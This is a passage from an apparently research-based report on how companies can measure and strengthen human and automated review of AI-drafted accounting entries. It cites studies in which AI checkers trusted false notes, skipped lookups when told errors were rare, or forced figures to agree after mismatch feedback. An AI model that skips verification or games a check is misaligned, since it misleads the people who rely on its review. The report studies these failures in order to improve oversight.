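More time per item would not fully solve the problem either. The managers in Wiles and colleagues' experiment had four minutes for each document and missed more than half of the errors, though the documents were much longer than a journal entry. *Thinking is Bad* reports that people inspecting software find fewer errors when they rush and also when the inspection goes on too long. Eighteen hours of checking would avoid the rush but would be too long.

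Deadlines make the shortage worse because the work arrives all at once. An agent can draft 1,200 entries overnight, and by the next morning Reed's review may be the only thing holding up the close. One person interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* said, "When I am rushing, I am more mindless." If a company uses all the time it saves with AI to publish its figures sooner, its reviewers get no extra time. The accountants in Choi and Xie's study spent some of the saved time on quality assurance, so how to use that time is management's choice.

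Reviewers can also do part of the work earlier. The company knows its March rent, insurance and depreciation well before 31 March. If Reed can review 700 such entries by the 25th, she will have almost 29 seconds for each of the other 500 in the same four hours. She still could not check every entry fully, but she could do so for 238 of them, nearly half, instead of 14%.

### Changing how people review

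Having people decide before they see the AI's answer can reduce automation bias. *Trusting the Tool* summarises earlier research in which this made people rely less on wrong advice. But if Reed calculates every accrual herself first, the agent saves her no work, and at two minutes each, 1,200 entries would take 40 hours. She could instead write a rough expectation before opening the draft, such as "about $40,000, like February". This takes a few seconds and would let her catch a mistaken $4,000, though not a mistaken $37,000. Calculating the figure in full first seems worth the time mainly for a small number of large estimates.

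Huang, Xiao and Wang (November 2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment*, build such a step into a procedure for accountants. The accountant records an independent estimate, then sees the AI's output with links to its sources, verifies the evidence and documents a conclusion. They say they have not shown that the procedure improves anyone's judgment, and they warn that mandatory verification can use up scarce time, become a formality, or make people more attached to their own first mistake. For example, if Reed had misread the worksheet herself and written down $4,000, she might have taken the agent's correct $40,000 for the error.

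Required source checks are the most likely to become a formality. If the software won't let Reed approve an entry until she has opened the worksheet, she can open and close it in a second. Research on visual search is also discouraging. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reports that people did not search more thoroughly when eye trackers were used to show them which parts of an image they had not yet looked at. Forcing people to wait before answering did not eliminate the low-prevalence effect either, which is a further reason to doubt minimum review times.

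Making the check easier seems better than making it compulsory. A link to the cell containing the meter reading would save Reed most of the 15 seconds she needs to find it. Such links need testing, though. Huang and colleagues had software search 1,406 pages of three banks' annual reports for the sources of 18 figures. The software ranked the right page first for only 13 of them, though it ranked the right page in the top three for all 18. Even with the right page, the reader has to find the figure and check that the AI interpreted it correctly.

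Correcting an error should also be easy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants, who were less likely to correct wrong suggestions from AI when doing so took extra effort. On many approval screens, approving takes one click, but rejecting requires a reason, a category and a message to the preparer. The company needs the reason for its records, but Reed could reject the entry with one click and explain later.

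According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations can make people rely too much on AI, but they reduce this when checking the answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. "Electricity fell because of mild weather and efficient scheduling" gives Reed nothing to check and may reassure her. She could find the mistake in seconds if the agent wrote "25,000 kilowatt-hours, cell D14, at $0.16" instead. A company could therefore ask its agent for the inputs and the calculation, without a narrative explanation.

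Another option is to change the question reviewers answer. Becker and colleagues describe an experiment in which people had to pick the item that most resembled the target, instead of deciding whether a target was present. The low-prevalence effect disappeared, but it returned when people then had to judge whether the item they had picked was a target. In a close, Reed could pick the three most doubtful entries in each batch of 50 and check them against their sources. The effect might not return, because she would answer the second question from documents rather than from her impression. Nobody seems to have tried this with accountants, but it would be easy to test. For 1,200 entries, Reed would make 72 full checks, which would take a little over an hour.

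### Changing who reviews, and how much

Smaller queues help only if reviewers get more time for each entry. Four batches of 300, with an hour for each, still leave 12 seconds per entry. In the research that Becker and colleagues summarise, splitting images in half did not reduce the low-prevalence effect. If four people each spend four hours on 300 entries, they have 48 seconds per entry, but the company pays for 16 hours of review instead of four.

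Two people could also review the same entries. If each independently finds 60% of the errors, together they find 84%, but in practice they tend to miss the same difficult ones. *Thinking is Bad* reports that people inspecting software alone find 40% to 60% of errors, and groups find 70% to 80%. *Spreadsheet Errors* (2008) describes group inspection of every cell as exhausting and expensive, and it still catches only about 80% of errors. In visual search, one study found that a second reader reduced the low-prevalence effect, and another found that it did not.

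Reviewers are more likely to want a second review when it is free to them. In Wiles and colleagues' experiment, 98% of the managers in the comparison group wanted one when it was free, but only 45% did when an unnecessary request cost them money. A company that offers free second reviews may get two hurried reviews, each by someone who expects the other to be careful. To avoid that, the company could have the second reviewer work without seeing the first one's conclusion, and only on entries where an error would have serious consequences.

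Rotating reviewers has weaker support. It rests mostly on the finding that people miss more errors the longer they work, which supports breaks and shorter sessions as much as new reviewers. A newcomer may question a wrong rule that Reed has stopped noticing, but won't know what electricity usually costs or which customers always pay late. Exchanging a few accounts between reviewers each quarter would keep most of this knowledge, though each handover would take some time.

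Training is the most popular remedy and probably helps somewhat. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US Military Academy with members of the public on a task in which they identified something, saw an AI recommendation and could then change their answer. The public switched to wrong advice in 9.0% of cases and the cadets in 3.9%. Training may explain the difference, but the two groups differ in many other ways. The cadets were not correspondingly more willing to accept correct advice.

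Simply telling people that AI makes mistakes is easier but achieves less. In one of the experiments in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 93% of those who got a warning later reported noticing errors, compared with 81.6% of those who didn't. The two groups' estimates of how often the AI was wrong did not differ significantly, at 24.4% and 20.5%. The European Union's AI Act also relies partly on awareness, requiring providers of high-risk AI systems to enable the people overseeing those systems to remain aware of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier object that the bias also depends on the design of the system and the organisation around it, which awareness doesn't change.

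Training on the agent's actual mistakes is likely to be more useful than a general warning. Reed could spend half an hour a month on errors that the company found after she or a colleague had approved them, with the source documents beside each one. She would learn, for example, that the agent sometimes drops a zero from meter readings. This training may not help with other kinds of error, however. When Becker and colleagues mixed known targets into a search task, much as a company might seed errors in a queue, people missed fewer real targets, but the benefit was largely confined to targets that resembled the known ones. Similarly, a reviewer who practises on dropped zeros may get much better at spotting them without getting better at noticing that a supplier's contract has changed.

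## Ways to measure and supplement human review

None of the research gives a detection rate that the manufacturer could safely assume for Reed, so the manufacturer has to measure how well she detects errors in its own entries. It can also add checks that don't depend on her attention.

### Seeded errors

A seeded error is a known error that the company puts in a reviewer's queue, but keeps out of the ledger, to see whether she finds it. Suppose internal audit seeds 40 errors over a quarter and Reed finds 28. Her measured detection rate is 70%, with a 95% interval of about 55% to 82%. Halving that interval's width would take about 160 seeded errors.

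The correction rate is little help in estimating how many errors remain unless the detection rate has also been measured. In the earlier example, Reed corrected 48 of the agent's 4,000 drafts. If she finds 70% of errors, about 69 drafts were wrong and about 21 of them remain uncorrected. Over the interval for her detection rate, the number remaining ranges from about 11 to 39. These estimates assume that all 48 corrections fixed real errors and that the seeded errors were as hard to find as the agent's own.

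Seeded errors are often too easy to find. In *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026), AI models that review software code scored 0.847 on synthetic defects but only 0.066 on real code changes. The scale runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of defects found with the share of warnings that were correct. The size of the changes may explain part of the gap, because scores also fell sharply on larger ones.

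The best source of realistic errors is probably the agent's own past mistakes, such as a zero dropped from a meter reading. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) tested an AI reviewer on similarly plausible errors in short briefs about companies' quarterly results. Some figures came from the wrong period or the wrong company, and others had two digits swapped. The reviewer caught 89% of the figures from the wrong company, which appeared twice in the same brief, but only 44% to 67% of each of the other kinds. An overall detection rate therefore depends on the mix of errors. If Reed finds all 20 wrong amounts but only 8 of 20 wrong accounts, the overall rate is 70%, while the separate rates are 100% and 40%.

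The mix should include omissions. Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers for *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* and ran the papers through several AI systems. Together the systems caught 93, and the seven they all missed were deletions. To test Reed on omissions, internal audit could hold back a real accrual, see whether she asks for it, and then release it in time for the close.

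A reviewer who objects to everything will find every seeded error, so internal audit should also count how often Reed questions correct entries. In *FinVerBench*, Panda (2026) tested AI models on companies' financial statements, some with inserted errors. In nine of the 14 complete runs, the model flagged at least 95% of the correct statements as wrong. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) measures false alarms with a clean copy of each research paper. It spreads 12 errors, from subtle to blatant, over three other copies so that no copy has unrealistically many.

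To keep the errors out of the ledger, the software could list them where Reed can't see them, let her approve or reject them as usual, and block them from posting either way. Before the books close, someone outside the accounting department should confirm that the company has withdrawn all 40. Someone also has to intercept Reed's rejections of these errors, or Chen may spend an hour chasing an invoice that doesn't exist. Seeding a copy of last month's queue would be safer, but Reed would know it was a drill and probably try harder.

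Reviewers can also learn to recognise the fakes. If every seeded invoice has a round amount and no emails attached, Reed's measured detection rate will rise while she misses as many real errors as before. Altered copies of real entries are harder to recognise. Seeding also makes errors more common in the queue, which can lead people to find a larger share of them, so the measured rate may be higher than the rate in months without seeding.

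### Blind reperformance

In blind reperformance, a second accountant redoes a random sample of approved entries from the source documents, without seeing the agent's draft or Reed's conclusion. This measures the real errors Reed missed, without using made-up ones.

Suppose the accountant reperforms 300 of the 3,952 entries that Reed approved unchanged, and three are wrong. At that 1% error rate, there would be about 40 errors among all the unchanged entries. The 95% interval is wide, at about 0.3% to 2.9%, or 13 to 115 errors. Adding the 48 errors that Reed corrected gives about 88 in total, so she found roughly 55% of them. Reperforming the 300 entries would take ten hours at two minutes each.

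The accountant shouldn't know the approved figure, because people tend to anchor on a number they have seen. AI checkers have the same weakness. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Lijo, 2026) reports that AI judges who could see an earlier score for the work they were grading anchored on it even when told to disregard it.

A random sample of entries can easily miss a rare large error. The company can instead sample by dollars, as auditors do, so that larger entries are more likely to be selected, or reperform every entry above a certain size. As in an audit, the accountant should use outside evidence where possible, such as the supplier's bill, and should look for missing entries separately, since a sample of recorded entries can't include them.

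### Two independent reviewers

If two people review the same entries separately, the overlap between their findings gives an estimate of how many errors both missed. Ecologists use the same method, called capture–recapture, to estimate how many fish live in a lake.

Suppose the first reviewer finds 30 errors, the second finds 24, and 18 of these are the same. The second reviewer found 18 of the first one's 30, or 60%. If she also found 60% of all the errors, her 24 imply a total of 40:

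estimated total = (30 × 24) / 18 = 40

Together they found 30 + 24 − 18 = 36 different errors out of an estimated 40, which leaves about four. The true total could be as high as about 45 through chance alone.

The estimate requires that finding an error doesn't make one reviewer any more or less likely to find it than the other reviewer's result would suggest. In other words, their successes have to be independent. That fails if both read the same AI explanation. Suppose there are really 60 errors, and for 20 of them the agent has written an explanation so plausible that both reviewers accept it. They then find 30 and 24 of the other 40:

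| 60 real errors | First finds | Second finds | Both find | Estimated total | Really remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers work independently | 30 | 24 | 12 | 60 | 18 |
| Both accept the agent's explanation for 20 errors | 30 | 24 | 18 | 40 | 24 |

In the second case the company would think four errors remained when there were 24. The overlap is larger because both reviewers can see only the same 40 errors, but the company could mistake it for a sign of thorough reviewing.

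A formula that Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, apply to pairs of AI models describes the problem for people too. If the reviewers miss shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of the errors, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, then:

share missed by both = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)]

Here one reviewer misses 50% of the 60 errors and the other misses 60%. If their misses were uncorrelated, both reviewers would miss the same 18 errors (30%). They actually both miss 24 (40%), which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.41.

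To reduce the correlation, the company could give the second reviewer the source documents and the proposed entry without the agent's explanation. Some errors will still be hard for everyone to find, so it is safer to treat the estimate as a minimum. But if the reviewers specialise, for example with one concentrating on payroll and the other on freight, they will rarely find the same errors, and the estimate will be too high.

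### COSO's other testing approaches

COSO's guidance, by Emett and colleagues, lists human review as one of five ways to test AI, along with performance testing, comparison of several models, monitoring of outputs, and third-party validation.

In **performance testing**, the company runs the agent on cases with known answers, such as 300 old entries that an accountant has rechecked. This estimates the error rate before review, which the company can't work out from the correction rate alone. The test should include awkward cases, such as a supplier that switches to quarterly billing, and the company should repeat it whenever the model changes. The test will understate the error rate if the agent has already seen the answers, for example because someone used the same entries to write its instructions.

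How a test is scored also matters, because a reconciliation that meets nine criteria out of ten still needs correcting. In *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), a test of AI on audit tasks, all 11 models scored more than 85% with partial credit, but the best one, Claude Opus 5.5, met every criterion in only 69% of its attempts.

The test should also check whether each entry cites the right supporting documents. In one part of the *FinBalance* test, 52% of the entries with the right accounts and amount cited the wrong documents. Such an entry would not misstate the accounts, but it would send Reed to the wrong invoice when she tried to check it.

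**Monitoring of outputs.** The company watches for unusual changes, such as a jump in reversed entries or a shift in the agent's confidence scores. Monitoring can cover every entry at little cost and may reveal a bad model update within hours. But it doesn't estimate the error rate, and it works poorly for errors that have always been there. For example, if the agent has recorded repairs as equipment since its first day, there will be no change to detect.

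In **third-party validation**, an outside specialist tests or certifies the system. Emett and colleagues recommend this especially for high-risk uses and for AI bought from a vendor. The specialist has less reason to be lenient than the people who chose the system. But a certificate for the vendor's standard product may be weak evidence of how the system performs with the manufacturer's own prompts, account list and data, so the manufacturer should check which configuration the specialist tested.

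### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Comparing models works only if they tend to make different mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers judge how pairs of sentences were related. With an average correlation of 0.39 between their errors, the nine models provided about as much information as 2.2 independent ones:

effective votes = *k* / [1 + (*k* − 1)ρ] = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

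By the same formula, two models are worth about 1.4 votes. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. When all the models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time.

These results may overstate the problem for accounting. Kohli treated the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, and people disagreed about many of the items. Whether a payment matches an invoice is usually much clearer. But the same correlation between Reed and a colleague would produce almost all of the underestimate in the two-reviewer example.

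Using models from different developers seems to help only a little. Gorbett and colleagues took 15 models whose weights anyone can download and had pairs of them judge the same true and false claims. In one analysis, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. In another analysis, that share rose slightly. The accuracy of the individual models mattered at least as much as their variety.

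The pattern also appears in work closer to the financial close. *Crypto Accounting Bench* (2026) tested models on journal entries for cryptocurrency transactions. The amounts were nearly always right, but models from every developer had trouble choosing the right account and including every line the entry needed. For estimates, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three older models, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. If two models both estimate that customers will fail to pay $1.2 million, the second estimate adds little evidence to the first.

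Adding more models has limited value too. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models on 330 mathematics problems, and all of them failed on the same 17. The correlations between pairs of models would have predicted only about half as many shared failures. No method of choosing among the models' answers could have produced a right one on those problems, although the wrong answers may still differ, which would at least alert someone.

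The evidence is more encouraging when the company uses a second model to raise objections. In Litvak's experiment, the best system found 71 of the 100 planted errors, and all the systems together found 93. Litvak didn't measure false alarms, so a person might have had to read many mistaken objections to find the extra 22 errors. Still, an objection from either model is a good reason to examine an entry, and if neither objects, that is only a weak reason to skip it.

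Gorbett and colleagues describe a way to find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. The company could ask two models whether a delivery took place before 1 April and, separately, whether it took place on or after 1 April. If both models answer yes to both questions, they share at least one error. The method can't reveal a consistent shared error, such as both models giving the same wrong date.

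### AI that trusts what it is told

An AI checker may also rely too much on the system it is supposed to check. In the experiments in *Trusting the Tool*, AI models received software code along with notes that supposedly came from an analysis program. When a note falsely said that a safety check was present, the models' detection of real flaws fell by up to 19 percentage points. False alarms never significantly reduced their accuracy, because the models tended to check the code themselves. An AI checker might similarly accept an accounting agent's statement that it has "agreed this to the invoice" without looking at the invoice.

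Telling the models to be sceptical did not reliably help. One model regained 12 points of accuracy when it verified each note in a separate step and was then shown which notes were false. The gain for a second model was smaller and not statistically significant.

Lijo found a similar problem when an AI reviewer received a false track record. The reviewer could look up any of a brief's nine figures, but its instructions put a price on each lookup. When the instructions correctly said that 30% of drafts contained an error, no wrong figure remained in the finished briefs. When they said 3%, the reviewer looked up nothing in 29 of 40 briefs, and 22.5% of the finished briefs contained a wrong figure. The reviewer corrected every wrong figure it looked up, so all the remaining errors were in figures it had not checked.

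Another version instructed the AI to treat such claims as unverified. In 26 of 40 reviews, the AI described the 3% figure as unverified and then checked nothing. The experiment used one model and is not direct evidence about people. Even so, a company that uses AI as a checker should probably withhold the first system's confidence score and track record, and specify which source documents the checker must open. The company can then confirm from the log that the checker opened them.

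### Posting by confidence

Emett and colleagues describe an agent that posts a match automatically only if its confidence exceeds a validated threshold and the match breaks no policy. Everything else goes to a person, with enough context to review it. After any approved change to the threshold, the company samples matches to confirm that the agent is still accurate.

Suppose the manufacturer's agent matches 10,000 customer payments to invoices in a quarter, with a threshold of 95%. Reed reviews the rest and finds 70% of the errors:

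| | Matches | Wrong before review | Corrected | Left in the ledger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posted automatically | 8,000 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Sent to Reed | 2,000 | 160 | 112 | 48 |

This is a sensible use of her time, because a match in her queue is 16 times as likely to be wrong as one the agent posts. But 40 confident errors never reach her, so they would remain even if she were a perfect reviewer. For example, if two customers each owe $8,200, the agent might credit the wrong one with 99% confidence.

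Before using the threshold, the company needs to know how many matches above it are wrong. A score of 95% doesn't necessarily mean that 95% of such matches are right. In this example 99.5% of the posted matches are right, but with another model or kind of customer the figure might be 90%. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate above the threshold is below 0.5%, the company would have to check about 600 matches and find no errors. It should also test that the policy exceptions work, such as the rule that a payment above $250,000 always goes to Reed.

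The company has to keep sampling posted matches, because Reed's queue doesn't show how many of them are wrong. A model update could make the agent more confident without making it more accurate. Her queue would shrink, which would look like an improvement, while more errors entered the ledger without review. Emett and colleagues also warn of "threshold creep", in which a company gradually automates too much. A manager who is late closing the books has a reason to lower the threshold to 90%.

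### Fixed rules and repeatable code

Some checks don't require judgment from a person or a language model. A program can compare the ledger's cash balance with data taken directly from the bank, confirm that debits equal credits, and look for two payments with the same supplier, invoice number and amount. It applies each rule to every entry in the same way, at any time of day.

These checks are very good at finding the errors they cover, but AI may rarely make some of those errors. In *Crypto Accounting Bench*, for example, the models' entries rarely failed to balance. A balancing rule also can't detect a roof wrongly recorded as a repair. Comparing recorded cash with the bank statement won't show that the agent credited a payment to the wrong customer, because the total is the same. A duplicate test based on invoice numbers will treat "881" and "0881" as different invoices, while a looser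 test will flag two legitimate rent payments of the same amount.

Who receives the result also matters. In a *FinBalance* experiment, a program told AI models where their balance sheets didn't match their own journal entries. After the models revised their work once, the share of exactly correct balance sheets rose by 30 to 33 percentage points. But smaller models became 13 to 52 points worse at recognising that the source documents contradicted each other. An agent told only that two figures differ may concentrate on making them match. The company could let the agent try to fix a difference, but it should keep a record of the original failure and show it to Reed.

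Companies can have AI write code, as KPMG's early adopters do, to extend fixed rules to work that used to need a person. Reed could then review one matching program instead of thousands of matches. She or a colleague who understands code would need to test it on difficult cases. The company would also have to lock the approved version so that neither staff nor the AI could change it without approval. Payments that don't fit the program's rules should go to a person.

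An error in the program would recur, so the company should still reperform a few of the program's results each month, especially when it gains a new kind of customer or invoice.

### How many human reviews to keep

A company can use these measurements to consider whether Reed needs to review every entry. FEI wants automation to increase as systems prove reliable, and one argument for this is that unnecessary reviews take time from necessary ones. If the company removes 1,000 routine entries from Reed's four-hour queue of 1,200, she has 72 seconds instead of 12 for each of the remaining 200, enough for the 55-second check described earlier.

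Lijo offers a simple model of when checking is worthwhile. Suppose it takes five minutes on average to check a draft for errors, ten minutes to fix an error, and 600 minutes to deal with it later if nobody catches it. Checking is then worthwhile only if the AI's error rate is above 5 / (600 − 10), or about 0.85%. A company would need about 352 checked drafts with no errors to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below this threshold, which is feasible for routine entries. The model ignores false alarms and assumes that each draft has at most one important error, so the threshold is only approximate.

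The same arithmetic is the best argument for keeping human review of material items. Suppose a missed error would take 60,000 minutes, or 1,000 hours, to fix because the company would have to correct its published accounts. The acceptable error rate falls to about 0.008%, and the company would need about 36,000 error-free drafts to show that the model meets it. A company with 160 material items a year would need 225 years to collect that many, and the vendor would replace the model long before then. For estimates, the company may not know which drafts were error-free.

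Material items are also few, so reviewing them takes little time. A person's approval doesn't guarantee much either, but that is a reason to strengthen the review of these items rather than drop it. If Reed would miss 30% of material errors, her review alone is far from enough, and the company should add a second reviewer or outside evidence.

The most defensible policy seems to be for a person to check every material item against its sources, and for fixed rules, random reperformance and comparisons of totals to replace the rushed review of routine items. Routine items still need these checks because many small errors can be material together. The company should restore full review if the measured error rate rises above its limit or if a new model has not been tested.

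### An evidence package for one reconciliation

Suppose the manufacturer has to show how well it controlled the matching of those 10,000 customer payments. Its package for the quarter could contain the following:

| Evidence | Result | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration log | One model version all quarter; two people approved the 95% threshold | The test results apply to the system in use | Whether the system was accurate |
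| Comparison with bank data | Receipts agree with the bank in all three months | Receipts are complete and the total is right | Whether the agent credited the right customers |
| Performance test | 294 of 300 known cases right | The agent's error rate was about 2% on familiar work | New kinds of payment |
| Blind reperformance of posted matches | 3 of 600 wrong | About 40 errors among the 8,000 posted matches; interval 14 to 117 | Rare large errors |
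| Reed's record of review | 112 of 2,000 matches corrected, with reasons | She caught errors, and the company knows which kinds | How many she missed |
| Seeded errors | 28 of 40 found | A detection rate of about 70%, so about 48 errors remain in her queue | Whether real errors are as easy to find |
| Blind reperformance of her unchanged approvals | 5 of 200 wrong | About 47 errors remain in her queue; interval 20 to 108 | Errors in the source documents |
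| Review of payments above $250,000 | All 35 compared with the customer's payment notice | Each large payment has direct evidence | Many small errors that add up |
| Follow-up log | Cause found for all eight errors from the two samples; staff searched for similar ones | The company acts on what it finds | Kinds of error that no test has revealed |

The seeded errors and the second reperformance sample both give an estimate of just under 50 errors remaining in Reed's queue. Their agreement is reassuring because the two methods have different weaknesses. If the reperformance estimate had been 150, it would probably have meant that the seeded errors were too easy to catch. Internal audit should run both tests, since Reed and the controller would benefit from good results.

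The package may not support a favourable conclusion. Suppose the company allows an error rate of up to 1% for automatic posting. The sample suggests a rate of 0.5%, but the interval runs up to about 1.5%, so the company has not yet shown that it meets its limit. It could test more matches, or raise the threshold so that more go to Reed.

The company also has to measure the errors in dollars. Crediting a payment to the wrong customer leaves the total that customers owe unchanged, but makes one customer look overdue and another look paid up, which could distort the estimate of unpaid debts. A few misplaced payments of $500 would hardly affect that estimate, but a single one of $240,000, just below the limit for individual review, might.
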